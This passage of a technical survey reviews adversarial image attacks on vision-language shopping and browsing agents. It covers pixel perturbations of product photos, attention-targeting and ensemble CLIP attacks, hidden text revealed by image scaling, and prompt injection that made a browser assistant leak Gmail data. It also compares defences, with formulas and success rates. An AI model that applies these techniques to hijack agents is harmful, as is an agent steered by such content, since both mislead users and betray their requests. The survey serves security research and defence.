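As before, k is the photo's position and r is the set of rivals. For output token t and attention head h, a_{t,h}(photo) is the sum of the attention weights from t to the photo's visual tokens, and a_{t,h}(screenshot) is the same sum over the whole screenshot. The output tokens come from the model's response when it selects the attacker's product. The researchers leave out tokens and heads with little attention on the image, because including them would waste effort.

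Because this objective uses the logarithm of the photo's share of attention, it keeps improving as the photo draws more attention, even after Chameleon's attention loss has almost levelled off. For the seller's thumbnail, raising the share from 0.8% to 7.8% improves the logarithm by 2.2, and raising it from there to 50% improves it by another 1.9.

At each step, PRAC averages the gradients over every position in the product grid. It replaces one rival only after each block of steps, to keep the gradient consistent within a block. At the end, the researchers choose among several versions of the perturbed photo by testing them with rivals not used in the optimisation.

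PRAC was tested on a mock shop with five products in a grid, which the agent reached from a blank browser page. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the agent chose the attacker's product in 83.7% of trials on average, compared with about 20% for the unaltered photo, the rate expected by chance. On Qwen3-VL, the rate was 93% to 94% when the agent wrote its reasoning first and 80.8% when it gave only an action. A conventional attack on the output text reached 60% to 65% with reasoning and 32.5% without.

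This is stronger evidence than Chameleon's attention loss that attention plays a causal role, because PRAC's objective contains only attention weights. It still doesn't prove that attention alone changes the choice. The pixel changes that attract attention may also alter what the photo's tokens represent, for example by making the product look like a better match. But an attacker doesn't need to know which explanation is right, and PRAC works without a fixed label, coordinates or web address.

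### Attacks on a detector and on the agent's written plan

Some agents use a separate program to locate buttons before the model decides what to do. Navot's *Magnetic Ads*, a University of Washington course project, attacked such a program through an advertisement. Navot trained YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector, on about 60 screenshots to find search bars and shopping buttons on three websites. Small changes to the advertisement's pixels then made the detector report all of these elements inside the advertisement. A usable version took less than a minute to compute on a laptop without a graphics processor, though a less visible one took longer.

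Navot optimised each advertisement on a single page but reports that it also worked on other pages and in other positions. Navot's project poster describes the success on other sites as "comparable", but neither document gives a success rate. If the claim holds, a likely reason is that a detector classifies each region of the screenshot largely by its own contents, without having to compare the advertisement with rival products or produce a label that changes. The finding may therefore be weak evidence about the large vision-language models that make an agent's decisions.

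The same advertisement stopped working on a device with a different screen resolution or after minor changes to how the detector prepared its input. Changing its position apparently reduced its effect much less than changing its scale.

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to WebMirage, attacked an earlier stage of the agent's work. SeeAct's model first describes the next action in words and then matches the description to an element on the page. *MIRAGE* optimised the content of a region of about 300 by 300 pixels so that the model would describe an action chosen by the attacker. That region covers about 10% of a 1280 by 720 pixel screenshot.

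MIRAGE changes the image in two ways. It partly regenerates the image with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and steers each step towards the attacker's target. It also perturbs the darkest 30% of the pixels by up to 16/255, because people notice changes there less. The regeneration has no such limit, so the result is not strictly an adversarial perturbation.

In tests on 163 tasks from real websites, MIRAGE controlled both the written description and the final choice of element in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases with SeeAct, depending on the model. It succeeded in 98.5% of cases with OpenClaw, an agent that predicts its action in one stage. Without the diffusion model, when only the dark pixels changed, the success rate for the written description fell from 95.7% to 73.6% on the LLaVA version of SeeAct. The lower figure is more relevant to a seller who has to keep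 the photo almost unchanged.

However, Dai and colleagues optimised each image for one screenshot and one task, which took about an hour on average. Their success rates show what an attacker can do with a known page, but their tests don't show that the same image would work on another page. They acknowledge that performance drops at other screen resolutions and suggest random resizing and cropping during optimisation to address this, but did not test it.

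### What the attacker has to know in advance

All these methods compute gradients through the model or detector they attack, so the attacker needs its parameters. The results on other models are much weaker.

The attacker also has to know what the website looks like. Zhang and colleagues assume that a site's layout stays stable for short periods, and they generate their training and test pages from the same template. WebMirage changes only the interchangeable positions on the page. PRAC's attacker must know what kind of grid the shop uses. These tests therefore cover new products in a familiar layout, but not a redesigned results page. After a redesign, a seller could compute a new perturbation and replace the photo if the shop allows it.

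The assumption about display size is the least tested. In WebMirage's tests, all the interchangeable images on a page had the same size, and Han and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each footprint they studied. Aichberger and colleagues used screenshots of one resolution. But a shopper may use a smaller screen or zoom in on the page, and the seller's photo may then appear at 200 pixels instead of 140.

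An attacker could add different image sizes to the range of pages S. But Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation, and a thumbnail that covers less than 1% of the screenshot leaves little room for one. None of the multi-page experiments on agents reports a success rate for a small photo shown at sizes not included in the optimisation.

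## Tests on unseen models and deployed products

Nearly all the success rates for optimisation over many pages come from tests on the same model that the attacker used to compute the perturbation. A seller may not know which model a shopper's agent runs on, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' parameters secret. The perturbation then has to work on an unseen model as well as an unseen page.

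A new page changes the photo's surroundings but not the model. The encoder still multiplies the photo's pixels by the weights that the attacker optimised against, and the language model still processes visual tokens in the same way. A new model can have entirely different weights. It may also cut the picture into squares of another size, resize it differently and format commands differently.

The approximation that Luo and colleagues used for crops treats a model's score as a weighted sum of pixel values, with each value's gradient as its weight. It also shows how much of a perturbation's effect can disappear on a new model. Suppose that the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score on model A, that all gradients have the same size, and that models A and B agree on the direction for a share q of the values. The perturbation then has 2q − 1 times as much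 effect on B as on A. The effect is zero if q is 50%, the level expected by chance. It is a tenth as large on B as on A if q is 55%, and half as large if q is 75%.

A perturbation can therefore make the target more likely on a new model, but not likely enough to change the agent's action.

### Related and unrelated models

Han and colleagues computed WebMirage perturbations on one model and tested them on others without further optimisation. They measured both the action and its probability. In the table, a lower loss means the attacker's command is more likely. The first six pairs are related models, such as successive versions, which largely share an image encoder and preprocessing. The last four pairs are unrelated models.

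| Computed on | Tested on | Attack success | Loss, original photo | Loss, perturbed photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% | 1.31 | 0.15 |
| Phi-3-Vision | Phi-3.5-Vision | 88.3% | 2.25 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% | 0.54 | 0.18 |
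| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3-Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% | 1.29 | 0.88 |

The attacker's command became more likely in all ten pairs of models, but the browser usually carried it out only when the models were related. For example, if a perturbation raises the probability of the seller's label from 5% to 30% while the label of the product that best fits the request stays at 50%, the loss improves a lot but the agent still clicks on the better match.

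The percentage drop in loss doesn't reliably predict how often the attack succeeds. The loss fell by 70% on OpenFlamingo and 66% on ShareGPT4V, yet the attack succeeded more than three times as often on ShareGPT4V, where the command had been more likely from the start.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar divide with Chameleon, but with much lower success rates. UI-TARS and OS-Atlas are both versions of Qwen2-VL, and perturbations transferred moderately well within this family. Those computed on Qwen2-VL succeeded in 14.11% of trials on OS-Atlas, and those computed on OS-Atlas succeeded in 19.17% of trials on Qwen2-VL. These figures probably come from tests on NetEase Cloud Music. If so, the same perturbations succeeded in 25.93% and 43.75% of trials on the models they were computed on, and kept about half of that success rate when transferred.

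Every pair that included LLaVA-1.5, as either source or target, had a success rate of 0.00%. Chameleon's test sets contain 1,200 pages per site, so the true rate for such a pair is probably below 0.3%. WebMirage had higher success rates between unrelated models, but its task was easier. Chameleon succeeds only if the model writes one exact web address, which it is unlikely to do by accident, whereas WebMirage succeeds if the model gives one of a few plausible labels.

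An attack can also fail on a model closely related to those it was optimised for. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one desktop patch for three Llama 3.2 models: the instruction-tuned versions with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and the smaller model before instruction tuning. After about 74,000 optimisation steps, the patch worked at least nine times out of ten on these models, even with random sampling. It failed on the larger model before instruction tuning, even though the optimisation had included one model of the same size and another at the same stage of training. The patch did make the target text slightly more likely on that model.

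Target length may explain part of the difference from WebMirage's results on related models. Suppose each target token has a 95% chance of remaining the new model's top choice, independently of the others. An 8-token target, typical for WebMirage, would then remain intact 66% of the time, compared with 18% for the 33-token target used for the Llama patch.

### Attacking several models at once

Attackers who lack a model's parameters often optimise a perturbation against a group of open models, called an ensemble. A perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to exploit something the unseen model shares with them.

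The approximation with gradients suggests how far this can go. If the gradients of any two models have a correlation of r, then the average gradient of N models has a correlation with the gradient of an unseen model of

r / √((1 + (N − 1)r) / N)

With r = 0.1, the correlation is 0.10 for one model and 0.18 for four, and it approaches √0.1, or about 0.32, as more models are added. Adding models therefore helps, but cannot fully replace access to the target when the models have little in common.

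Wu and colleagues used an ensemble of four CLIP models for their black-box attack. Each CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers. The cosine of the angle between these lists is high when the picture matches the phrase. The attack solves

maximise Σᵢ [ cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻)) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model. The target text z is what the attacker wants the photo to resemble, such as "a white cellphone". The negative text z⁻ describes what the photo really shows, such as "a black cellphone". The first term pulls the photo towards the false description, and the second pushes it away from the true one.

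Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and counted how often GPT-4V's caption matched the target text.

| Version of the attack | Captions matching the target |
|---|---|
| Four CLIP models, with negative text | 71% |
| Four CLIP models, without negative text | 46% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels only | 31% |
| ViT-B/16 only | 23% |
| ViT-L/14 only | 20% |
| ViT-B/32 only | 9% |

The ensemble attack succeeded on 71% of images with a single perturbation per image, which is more than four separate chances would explain. If the four single-model attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work for 61% of images, and an attacker would still have to find out which one.

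GPT-4V received these images alone, so the ablation measures only transfer between models. The effect shrinks further inside an agent. When GPT-4o captioned each image for its own agent, 38% of the captions served the attacker's goal, and the full attack succeeded in 19% of trials. When the agent had only the screenshot, the attack succeeded in 10% of trials.

The objective also cannot specify a command, such as a click on element 21, because it only moves a photo towards a short description and includes no user request, page or response. A seller could use it to make a product look like something else to the agent and hope that the agent then prefers it.

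### Random crops

The highest success rates against commercial models come from M-Attack. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on images shown alone. M-Attack also uses CLIP models, three of them, but its target is another picture. At each of 300 steps, it crops a random part covering at least half of the altered image and enlarges the crop to full size. It then changes the pixels so that the CLIP models' output for the crop moves closer to their output for the target picture.

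The table shows the percentage of 100 images for which the attack succeeded.

| Perturbation budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 8/255 | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 95 | 78 | 29 |

With the largest budget, the rate was also 95% on GPT-4.5 and 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but only 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so success on one company's models is weak evidence of success on another's. Reasoning gave little protection, possibly because the reasoning models process images the same way as the ordinary ones and reason only in text.

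These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. The attacked model captioned both the altered image and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if an automated judge scored the captions' similarity above 0.3. Li, Zhao and colleagues also listed keywords for each target picture by hand. GPT-4o's caption contained at least half of them for 54% of images and all of them for 13%. If the seller needs the agent to notice one specific false detail, these keyword figures are more relevant than the 95%.

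The crops are important because they prevent overfitting. When the researchers optimised the whole image at every step, it matched the target picture more closely on the CLIP models but worked worst on the commercial ones. Wu and colleagues similarly found that optimising at high resolution made perturbations fit the stand-in models better but work less well on the real target.

However, cropping prepares the perturbation for a photo that is enlarged and partly cut off, while a results page shrinks the photo and adds other content around it. Li, Zhao and colleagues gave the commercial models 224-by-224-pixel images with nothing around them. Their results are strong evidence that small perturbations can transfer to commercial models, but do not show how much of the effect would remain in a thumbnail.

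Dai and colleagues report that MIRAGE generally transferred better than the attacks they compared it with. But they consider its transfer to black-box models inherently limited, because it changes only a restricted part of the page and tries to keep those changes inconspicuous.

### Confusing a model instead of steering it

An attacker who only wants an agent to malfunction has an easier goal than the seller, because many different wrong outputs will do. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, suggest that website owners could use such images to keep AI agents away. Their attack makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next token it will write. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

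H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v among the 50 most likely ones. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all 50 are equally likely.

One of their experiments comes close to testing an embedded image. They took a web page screenshot of 1024 by 576 pixels and optimised a fixed square of 224 by 224 pixels in its centre, about 9% of the area, with no limit on the pixel changes. Entropy rose to about three times its normal level, averaged over four open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. They had optimised the square on these same four models, and they didn't test it on an unseen model or in another position.

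Their tests on unseen models used perturbations that covered the entire screenshot. With unlimited changes, the best setting raised entropy on open models by a factor of 1.65 on average. With a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the factor was at most 1.13. The unaltered page had an entropy below 0.6, so the increase was less than 0.08 on a scale with a maximum of about 3.9.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki also sent the altered screenshots to commercial models and asked for a description. When the changes were unlimited, GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro each described nonexistent content in at least one setting. GPT-5.1, for example, described a football match. Grok 4 refused to answer, and Gemini 3.0 correctly reported corrupted static. When the changes were kept small, the models described the website accurately.

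This is among the more recent evidence on commercial models, but it is not directly relevant to the seller. The perturbations that worked were plainly visible and filled the whole input, and no agent had to choose an action. The failure at 2.5/255 also does not rule out success at 16/255, since M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 26% to 95% when its budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255. Hoscilowicz and Janicki used a basic optimisation method and attribute the failure partly to it.

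### Text that only has to stay legible

An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by writing instructions in the image. Most vision-language models can read text, and text doesn't have to match a particular encoder's gradients, so the attacker needs no access to the model. The attack works wherever the text remains legible and the model follows it.

In *AgentTypo*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) automated this approach. Their program searches for a text position, size, colour and transparency that let several captioning models reproduce the text while the image still looks similar to the original. A more advanced version also rewrites the text using feedback from a simulated agent. They tested it on 77 of Wu and colleagues' tasks and compared it with the CLIP attack. The table gives success rates when the attacker could change only the image.

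| Model running the agent | Perturbation through CLIP | Readable text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14% | 31% |

The gap between readable text and the perturbation was widest when the attack had to convey precise information. When the agent had to report a wrong email address, readable text succeeded 65% of the time and the perturbation never did. A perturbation can make a phone look white to a model, but the CLIP attack cannot reliably spell out an address.

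Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the perturbation's low success rate partly to rescaling, but Wu and colleagues found that rescaling the finished image made little difference. Limited transfer from CLIP and the difficulty of encoding exact text are more convincing explanations.

The comparison somewhat favors readable text over the perturbation. The text changes the image visibly, and the advanced version of AgentTypo could revise its wording up to 20 times. The agents also captioned every image separately, so a model could read the text at full size and include it in the caption. The results therefore don't show how well the text would work in a screenshot alone.

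The text must stay legible when the image shrinks. If the seller's photo goes from 560 to 140 pixels wide, letters 40 pixels high become 10 pixels high, which a model can probably still read. Letters 20 pixels high become 5 pixels high and are likely to blur. Unlike with a perturbation, the seller can check for this damage by looking at a thumbnail, but anyone else who looks closely can also see the text.

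### Image scaling and browsing products

Resizing can also reveal text that was invisible at full size. When a resizing method uses only a few of the original pixels, those pixels determine what the model receives, while a person looking at the full-size image mostly sees the others.

The security company Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), used this effect against deployed products. The large image looked harmless, but the smaller version that reached the model contained instructions, and the researchers got systems to leak user data. They list Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant and the agent product Genspark among the affected systems. Image-scaling attacks were known before this work, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling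 Attack*.

This attack depends on resizing, which usually weakens an adversarial perturbation. It transfers between products that run on different models because those products may shrink images in the same way, and any model that can read may follow the text once shrinking makes it visible. The attacker has to predict the software's resizing method rather than the model's gradients.

In Trail of Bits's scenario, a user sends the image directly to the AI system. A product photo on a results page goes through at least one extra step, because the browser shrinks it before the agent takes a screenshot. If the agent then shrinks the screenshot too, the hidden text has to appear after both steps. The required pattern would depend on the thumbnail's size and perhaps its position, so an image that works when uploaded may not work on a shop page.

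Trail of Bits' *prompt injection* page describes an audit of the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The audit found four techniques that could make the assistant send out a user's private Gmail data by imitating security checks, system instructions and user requests. These techniques show that content can hijack a deployed browsing agent, but they used misleading instructions rather than changing how the agent perceives a photo.

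The experiments that tested small perturbations on agents running commercial models used models released by 2024. Between them, Wu and colleagues and AgentTypo tested Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three OpenAI models, from GPT-4V to GPT-4o mini, in research agents on imitation websites. Newer models may process images differently, and browsing products add their own software, so the rates from these experiments could be too high or too low for an agent that shoppers use today.

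## Experiments with defences

A perturbation that stops working after a small resize seems easy to defend against. A shop could recompress every photo that sellers upload, and an agent's developer could blur screenshots or relabel the elements on a page. Random resizing and cropping failed as classifier defences once attackers optimised perturbations to survive them, but a seller with one thumbnail can alter much less of the input than an attacker who controls the whole image. However, anything that damages a perturbation may also damage the product photos and small text that the agent needs.

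### Compression, blur and noise

Han and colleagues tested simple image processing against WebMirage, with an attack budget of 16/255. They processed every product image on the page, including those of rival products. Clean accuracy, the percentage of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that the undefended agent could complete.

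| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Adding noise prevents ordinary tasks from succeeding almost as often as it prevents attacks. At 8/255 it stops 11% of the attacks and 10% of the ordinary tasks that would otherwise succeed, and at 16/255 it stops 50% and 42%. Blur is the only defence in the table that doesn't reduce success on ordinary tasks, but it stops only about one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

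JPEG compression works differently from noise. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by 64 coefficients for coarse and fine patterns, and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of some step Q. Suppose that Q is 10 and a clean coefficient is 42, which JPEG stores as 40. A perturbation that raises it to 44 disappears, because 44 also rounds to 40. But a perturbation that raises it to 46 becomes larger, because 46 rounds to 50. In general, a change d is sure to disappear if

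|d| < Q/2 − |r|

where r is the difference between the clean coefficient and the nearest multiple of Q. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, used this condition to predict how much of a perturbation JPEG would remove. The predictions had only a weak correlation with the agent's accuracy under attack (0.26 on shop pages), so this rounding explains only part of the protection.

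The condition suggests that JPEG should work better against attacks with small budgets. PRAC, the attention attack by Seip and Hein, has a budget of 8/255. JPEG at quality 75 lowered its success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance. WebMirage's success rate was still 75.2% at the same setting. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the budget may not be the only reason for the difference in results. When Seip and Hein included JPEG in the optimisation, PRAC's success rate rose to 53.3%.

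Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of website image processing that isn't intended as a defence. They shrank the perturbed photo to half its width, compressed it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged it again. Perturbations built from smooth patterns made the agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages before this processing and on only 2 afterwards. Perturbations optimised through random compression, rescaling, noise and blur worked on 37 pages before and 31 afterwards.

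The smooth patterns failed, which is surprising because averaging should leave them nearly intact. Perhaps the model's choice depended on small details that the processing changed. Making a perturbation smooth helped much less than including the processing in the optimisation. These perturbations had a budget of 64/255, four times the usual one, and people could see them, so the result doesn't show that a nearly invisible perturbation would survive as well.

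### Why the same noise had such different effects

Zhang and colleagues proposed that websites add random noise to uploaded images. Their results against Chameleon were far better than those of Han and colleagues against WebMirage. The Chameleon figures below are for the social network RedNote.

| Attack and model | Attack budget | Success without noise | Success with noise of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
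| WebMirage, average | 16/255 | 91.9% | 81.4% |
| Chameleon, LLaVA-1.5 | 32/255 | 60.75% | 11.84% |
| Chameleon, OS-Atlas | 32/255 | 26.42% | 1.09% |

WebMirage kept 89% of its success rate, while Chameleon kept 19% on one model and 4% on the other. Chameleon's larger perturbation budget should have made it more resistant to the noise, which was a quarter as large as Chameleon's perturbation but half as large as WebMirage's.

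Target length is a more plausible cause, but it probably doesn't explain the difference alone unless Chameleon's tokens were also easier to spoil. WebMirage needs an average of 9.5 tokens to be right, while Chameleon needs an exact command with a full web address. If noise spoils each token independently, WebMirage's figures imply that a token stays correct about 98.7% of the time. At that rate, a 30-token command would keep 68% of its success rate, and it would take a command of about 130 tokens to bring this down to 19%.

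Chameleon succeeded less often to begin with, so many of its successes may have been by a narrow margin. An agent that can no longer see the photos clearly may also click on WebMirage's product by accident, but it would almost never write Chameleon's web address by accident.

The choice of model matters too, as the two Chameleon results show. No experiment separates these causes. Separating them would require testing both kinds of target on the same model, with the same budget and the same pages.

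Zhang and colleagues show that the noise visibly degrades photographs, but they don't report how it affects ordinary tasks. Han and colleagues measured a loss of about 10 percentage points, which suggests that the noise would hinder agents as well as human shoppers. A shop would also have to add the noise after resizing. If it added uniform noise of up to 8/255 to the seller's 560-pixel upload, averaging pixels to make a 140-pixel thumbnail would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 4.6 levels to about 1.2.

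### Purification with a diffusion model

A more elaborate defence adds enough random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and fill in plausible detail. Seip and Hein considered this too slow for an agent that takes a new screenshot at every step, and noted that nobody had tested it on the interfaces these agents use.

Lin and colleagues ran that test seven months later. Their agent, based on Qwen3-VL, had to find a named product among five on a 960 by 540 pixel shop page, and the attacker perturbed the photo of one of the other four. The table gives the agent's accuracy under attack, so higher is better for the defender. The clean cost is how many percentage points of accuracy the agent loses because of the defence when there is no attack.

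| Defence | Clean cost | Accuracy, attacker unaware of defence | Accuracy, attacker optimises through defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion purifier, page shrunk to 256 × 256 | 16.5 | 79.2% | not tested |

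For the same loss of accuracy on clean inputs, the purifier protected the agent far better than JPEG did, and it kept much more of its protection when the attacker knew which defence was in use. That attacker optimised the perturbation on the same page used for the test, an advantage that a seller lacks. But a longer optimisation might have produced a stronger attack. When the researchers tripled the number of steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 2.5 points with the standard purifier and by 15 points with a simpler one.

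The last row of the table shows why a defender can't simply shrink the whole screenshot. Existing purifiers resize their input to the size that the diffusion model was trained on, which makes small text unreadable. This lowered the score on a set of questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Processing the image at full size in overlapping tiles reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but required 20 runs per image and a vote among the answers. On shop pages, the purifier needed four runs of about a second each on a data-centre graphics processor. This is slow for an agent that takes dozens of actions, but much faster than the original 200-step version, which took 46 seconds per run.

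Purifying only the perturbed photo would have fewer drawbacks than purifying the whole page, but the defender has to find the photo first. Adding more noise where the image encoder was most active gave no clear benefit over using one level for the whole page. Estimating the right amount of noise from the image gave 56.7% accuracy under attack, against 75.0% for a fixed amount that reduced accuracy on clean inputs equally. The gap arose because the estimator classed smooth perturbations as normal content.

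Purifying only the product photos doesn't help much either. The agent uses these photos to choose, and purifying them caused nearly all of the drop in performance on unattacked pages.

### Random candidate labels

WebMirage has to make the model output the current label of the attacker's product. Han and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing ordinary labels, such as A, with six-character codes that changed at every step. Across 630 shopping tasks and five models, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the defence also made the agent almost useless, reducing its accuracy without an attack from 100% to 15.9%.

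The attack may have failed mainly because the models could not reliably copy the codes. With LLaVA-1.5, the agent completed 10.8% of its ordinary tasks, and the attacker succeeded in 11.8% of trials. With MiniCPM-o, the figures were 5.3% and 5.5%. If the completion rate on ordinary tasks roughly measures how often a model can copy the right code, the perturbation still controlled most of the choices that the models could express.

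Han and colleagues suggest that training could teach models to use random labels, but they leave open whether the protection would last. It may not, because WebMirage already makes models choose a photo and look up its label, so a model that copies random labels reliably might also copy the perturbed product's label. Newer models may be able to copy random labels reliably without special training. Random labels would probably protect even less against PRAC, which doesn't target a label.

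### Checking each image separately

Another defence compares the caption given to an agent with the model's own description of the image. Wu and colleagues tested this on an agent that received captions from a separate captioner. Without the defence, the attacker hijacked the agent in 31% of trials by fooling the captioner. In the defended version, GPT-4o also captioned each image, and its caption replaced the original if the two disagreed. This reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

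The check works because the perturbation targeted one captioner and GPT-4o is a different model. However, it loses any protection that the screenshot provides, because GPT-4o receives each image alone and at full size, which is when perturbations work best.

An attacker who expects the check can target GPT-4o instead. The CLIP attack made 38% of the captions GPT-4o wrote serve the attacker's goal, so it could succeed in at most 38% of trials, even if the agent obeyed all of those captions. A stronger attack on GPT-4o would raise this limit.

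The check could make an agent that previously used only screenshots more vulnerable, because the CLIP attack worked about twice as often when GPT-4o also captioned the images separately. The check also takes a lot of computation, since every image on a page needs its own call to the model.

Han and colleagues tried a similar check against WebMirage, but it lowered the attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 90.5%, and clean accuracy fell to 92.5%. WebMirage doesn't need to change how a model describes a photo. For example, a caption can correctly identify a guitar while the perturbation makes the agent prefer that guitar to the others.

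### Prompts, verifiers and guards

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore malicious content. Zhang and colleagues added such an instruction for LLaVA-1.5, and Chameleon's success rate on RedNote fell from 60.75% to 60.21%. Wu and colleagues found no benefit against their captioner attack, even when they told the model to stop as soon as it noticed an inconsistency. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the success rate from 31% to 27.5%.

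Asking the model to reconsider sometimes helps more. When Seip and Hein asked four models to reflect on their choice, PRAC's success rate fell by 26.7 points on Qwen3-VL, to 66.6%, and by 13.1 on EvoCUA, 4.2 on Kimi-VL and 0.2 on GLM-4.6V. An instruction to rank the user's wishes above anything on the page lowered the success rate by at most 7.5 points. These prompts are meant to counter instructions on the page, but a perturbed photo doesn't contain any, and the model may rate the attacker's product as the best choice.

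Zhang and colleagues also tested a separate check, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each action with the user's request before the agent carried it out. On NetEase Cloud Music, Chameleon's success rate against OS-Atlas fell from 43.75% to 36.42%. This drop is small, even though the attack opens a website unrelated to the request. The check also blocked some legitimate actions and slowed the agent down.

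Clicks on products are harder to catch. WebGuard, which assesses whether an action is risky, left WebMirage's success rate unchanged at 91.9%, and WebSentinel, which checks pages for malicious text, lowered it to 86.5%. Neither had much effect on clean accuracy. Clicking on a guitar is a normal action for an agent that is shopping for guitars, so these tools have little to detect.

Verifiers can also be attacked. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator that reviewed the agent's whole attempt and could make the agent try again. When the evaluator received accurate captions, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When it received the same false captions as the agent, the rate rose to 36%, because the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones. A component that scored possible actions in advance gave similar results: 26% with accurate captions and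 38% with false ones.

### Retraining the image encoder

All these defences leave the attacked model as it is. Adversarial training changes the model by solving

minimise over θ: E_x [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ]

where θ is the model's parameters and L is its loss on the correct output. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful perturbation for each training image, and the outer minimisation trains the model to withstand it. A seller should find it harder to fool such a model with a thumbnail than with a full image, since the training covers changes to every pixel and the thumbnail contains few of them.

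Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested encoders hardened in this way on shopping screenshots. Each of their 200 scenarios showed a cheap product and an expensive one, and the user wanted the cheap one. Their attack, PriceBlind, perturbed the expensive product's photo by up to 8/255. Two undefended agents chose that product in 82% and 79% of scenarios, compared with 4% when the photo was unaltered.

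The hardened encoders only partly reduced the attack's success rate. Combining them with a verification step before the agent acted brought it below 10%, with some loss of clean accuracy. The verification step may account for much of the drop, because the price is printed on the page and a verifier can compare numbers. It would have no such check when several products fit the request and the perturbation only changes which one the agent prefers. PriceBlind's attacker had the test screenshot or equivalent knowledge of its layout, so the experiment doesn't show how hardened encoders would perform against a perturbation optimised over many pages.

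Seip and Hein call on the developers of open models such as Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V to make them robust, for example through adversarial training. Their results give good reason to start with these base models, because companies that build agents on an open model can inherit its weakness. Perturbations computed on Qwen3-VL had almost the same success rate, within 1.2 points, on two of the three further-trained versions they tested.

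## Why the studies report different success rates

The patches that Aichberger and colleagues optimised over many screens worked on every unseen screen when the model always output its most probable token. When Zhang and colleagues later tested the same method for comparison with Chameleon, its average success rates were 5.8% to 11.1%. Other attacks also did worse when the developers of a competing attack tested them. The ranges in the table cover different models or agents, and WebMirage's ranges for unseen pages also cover different types of website. The captioner attack is by Wu and colleagues.

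| Attack | Original result | Retested by the developers of | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image patches | 100% on unseen screens | Chameleon | 5.8–11.1% on unseen pages |
| Chameleon | 16.6–50.1% on unseen pages | WebMirage | 16.6–18.4% on seen pages, 0–12.5% on unseen pages |
| Captioner attack | 31% with GPT-4o, 67% with GPT-4V | WebMirage | 8.9–15.6% on seen pages, 0–5.5% on unseen pages |
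| WebInject | 96.3–97.5% | MIRAGE | 17.2–75.4% |

All the retests of older attacks come from papers that introduce a new attack. The researchers designed the new attack for the test environment but had to adapt the older one to it, so a low success rate for the older attack may come from the adaptation.

### What the retests changed

Zhang and colleagues optimised each perturbation over 12 screenshots that they made by hand, as in the original experiment with malicious image patches. But the original patches stayed in one place and covered about a seventh of the screen, while the photo in the retest moved around the page. Zhang and colleagues also changed the target to a command to open a web address, and they attacked four models that did not include Llama 3.2, the model in the original tests.

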